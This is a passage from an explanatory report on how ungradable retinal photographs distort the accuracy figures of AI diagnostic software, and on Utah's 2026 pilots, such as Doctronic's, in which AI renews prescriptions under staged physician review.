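| All 20 | 92 | 92% |
| 10 | 82 | 82% |
| None | 72 | 72% |

The software is the same in each row. A developer could report 90% in all three situations by excluding ungradable patients, and the clinic might never notice that up to 20 people with disease had gone undiagnosed.

Counting every ungradable photograph as a positive result lowers specificity. Suppose 120 of the 900 people without the disease also have ungradable photographs, and the software clears 702 of the other 780. Its specificity is 90% among the people it grades, but 78% (702/900) among all 900 if a failed photograph counts as a referral. The lower figure better reflects how many healthy people have to make an unnecessary trip.

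If only 64% of the 72 patients with positive results attend, as in the trial with young people, about 46 of them see a specialist. If half of the 20 without a result also attend, about 56 of the clinic's 100 patients see a doctor who can treat them. Help with transport and appointments might raise that number more than better photographs could.

The same calculation applies to IDx-DR. It detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87%), but gave no result for 33 other participants whose disease status was known. If disease was as common among those 33 as in the rest of the trial, about eight had it, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to 84%. In the worst case, if all 33 had it, sensitivity would be 75%. The target was above 85%, so even a failure rate of 4% can affect whether a system appears to meet its target.

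### What regulators and journals ask for

The FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns against leaving unclear results out of performance calculations, because doing so can make a test look better than it is. The agency's rules for retinal diagnostic software require developers to evaluate performance across the full range of results the device can give and to provide training on how to take usable photographs.

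Reporting guidelines include similar requests. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate results and missing data. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for trials of AI, they should report how they identified and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data. A reader should therefore be able to find out how many patients had no result and recalculate sensitivity under different assumptions.

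These documents mainly concern the test itself and do not generally require developers to find out whether patients without a result saw a specialist. Without that information, nobody can tell which row of the table describes a real clinic.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, AI systems have begun to make some prescription decisions, and a physician handles the cases they escalate. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can temporarily waive its own rules for companies that test AI under state supervision. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had four such pilots by October 2026, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

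The first pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its chatbot renews existing prescriptions for up to 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted medicines, including blood thinners, antidepressants and diabetes drugs. The chatbot may not handle controlled substances, change a dose or start a new treatment.

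The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle. After checking a national prescription database, the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that the drug requires. It sends the case to a physician if:

- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or is too complex
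- the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication from the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician

The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not give them, so outsiders cannot tell how uncertain the system must be before it escalates a case.

Physician review loosens in stages. Nolla's pilot, which issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments, follows a similar plan, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026).

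| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

The agreement with Doctronic lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next stage.

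### What the first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures from Doctronic's first five months, when a physician still reviewed every request. The percentages work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
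| Escalate to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought the AI too cautious) |

The system escalated harder cases. Physicians thought that 69% of the requests it escalated needed a physician, and wanted more information for 9% of those it recommended renewing. If it had recommended renewal every time, physicians would presumably have objected to about 25 requests in 100 instead of 6. It also escalated nine in 100 unnecessarily, and the state says it is in no hurry to reduce that number.

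The agreement rates probably make the system look better than it is. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a side effect it had failed to ask about. Utah has begun an independent review.

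The disagreements matter more once physicians stop checking prescriptions in advance. If the 9% rate persisted, 1,000 automatic renewals would include about 90 for which a physician would have wanted more information. The monthly sample of 5% to 10% in the last stage would include only about five to nine of these, and only after the patients had their medicine. Many patients would come to no harm, since a missing blood result is often normal when it arrives. The sample can reveal a pattern of mistakes, but it would not protect most of the patients affected.

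About three months into the pilot, Utah reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the company rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considers unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

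Physicians in Utah objected to the way the pilot began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, arguing that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. This would be hard for an escalation rule to catch, because a stable patient with no side effects can still be better off with a different drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state thoroughly vets each company's safety plan and monitors the pilot closely.

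Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the pilot's five-member oversight board includes no doctors. In July physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to make renewals fully automatic soon. Those prescriptions will still carry a physician's name, but under the agreement the state will not discipline a physician who relied on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue the company.

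If Doctronic's system cannot confirm a patient's identity or read the prescription label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of an answer or a referral to a physician. Someone with an old label or a poor phone camera could run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a reply. Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepts and denies each month, but the agreement does not specify whether these patients count as denied.
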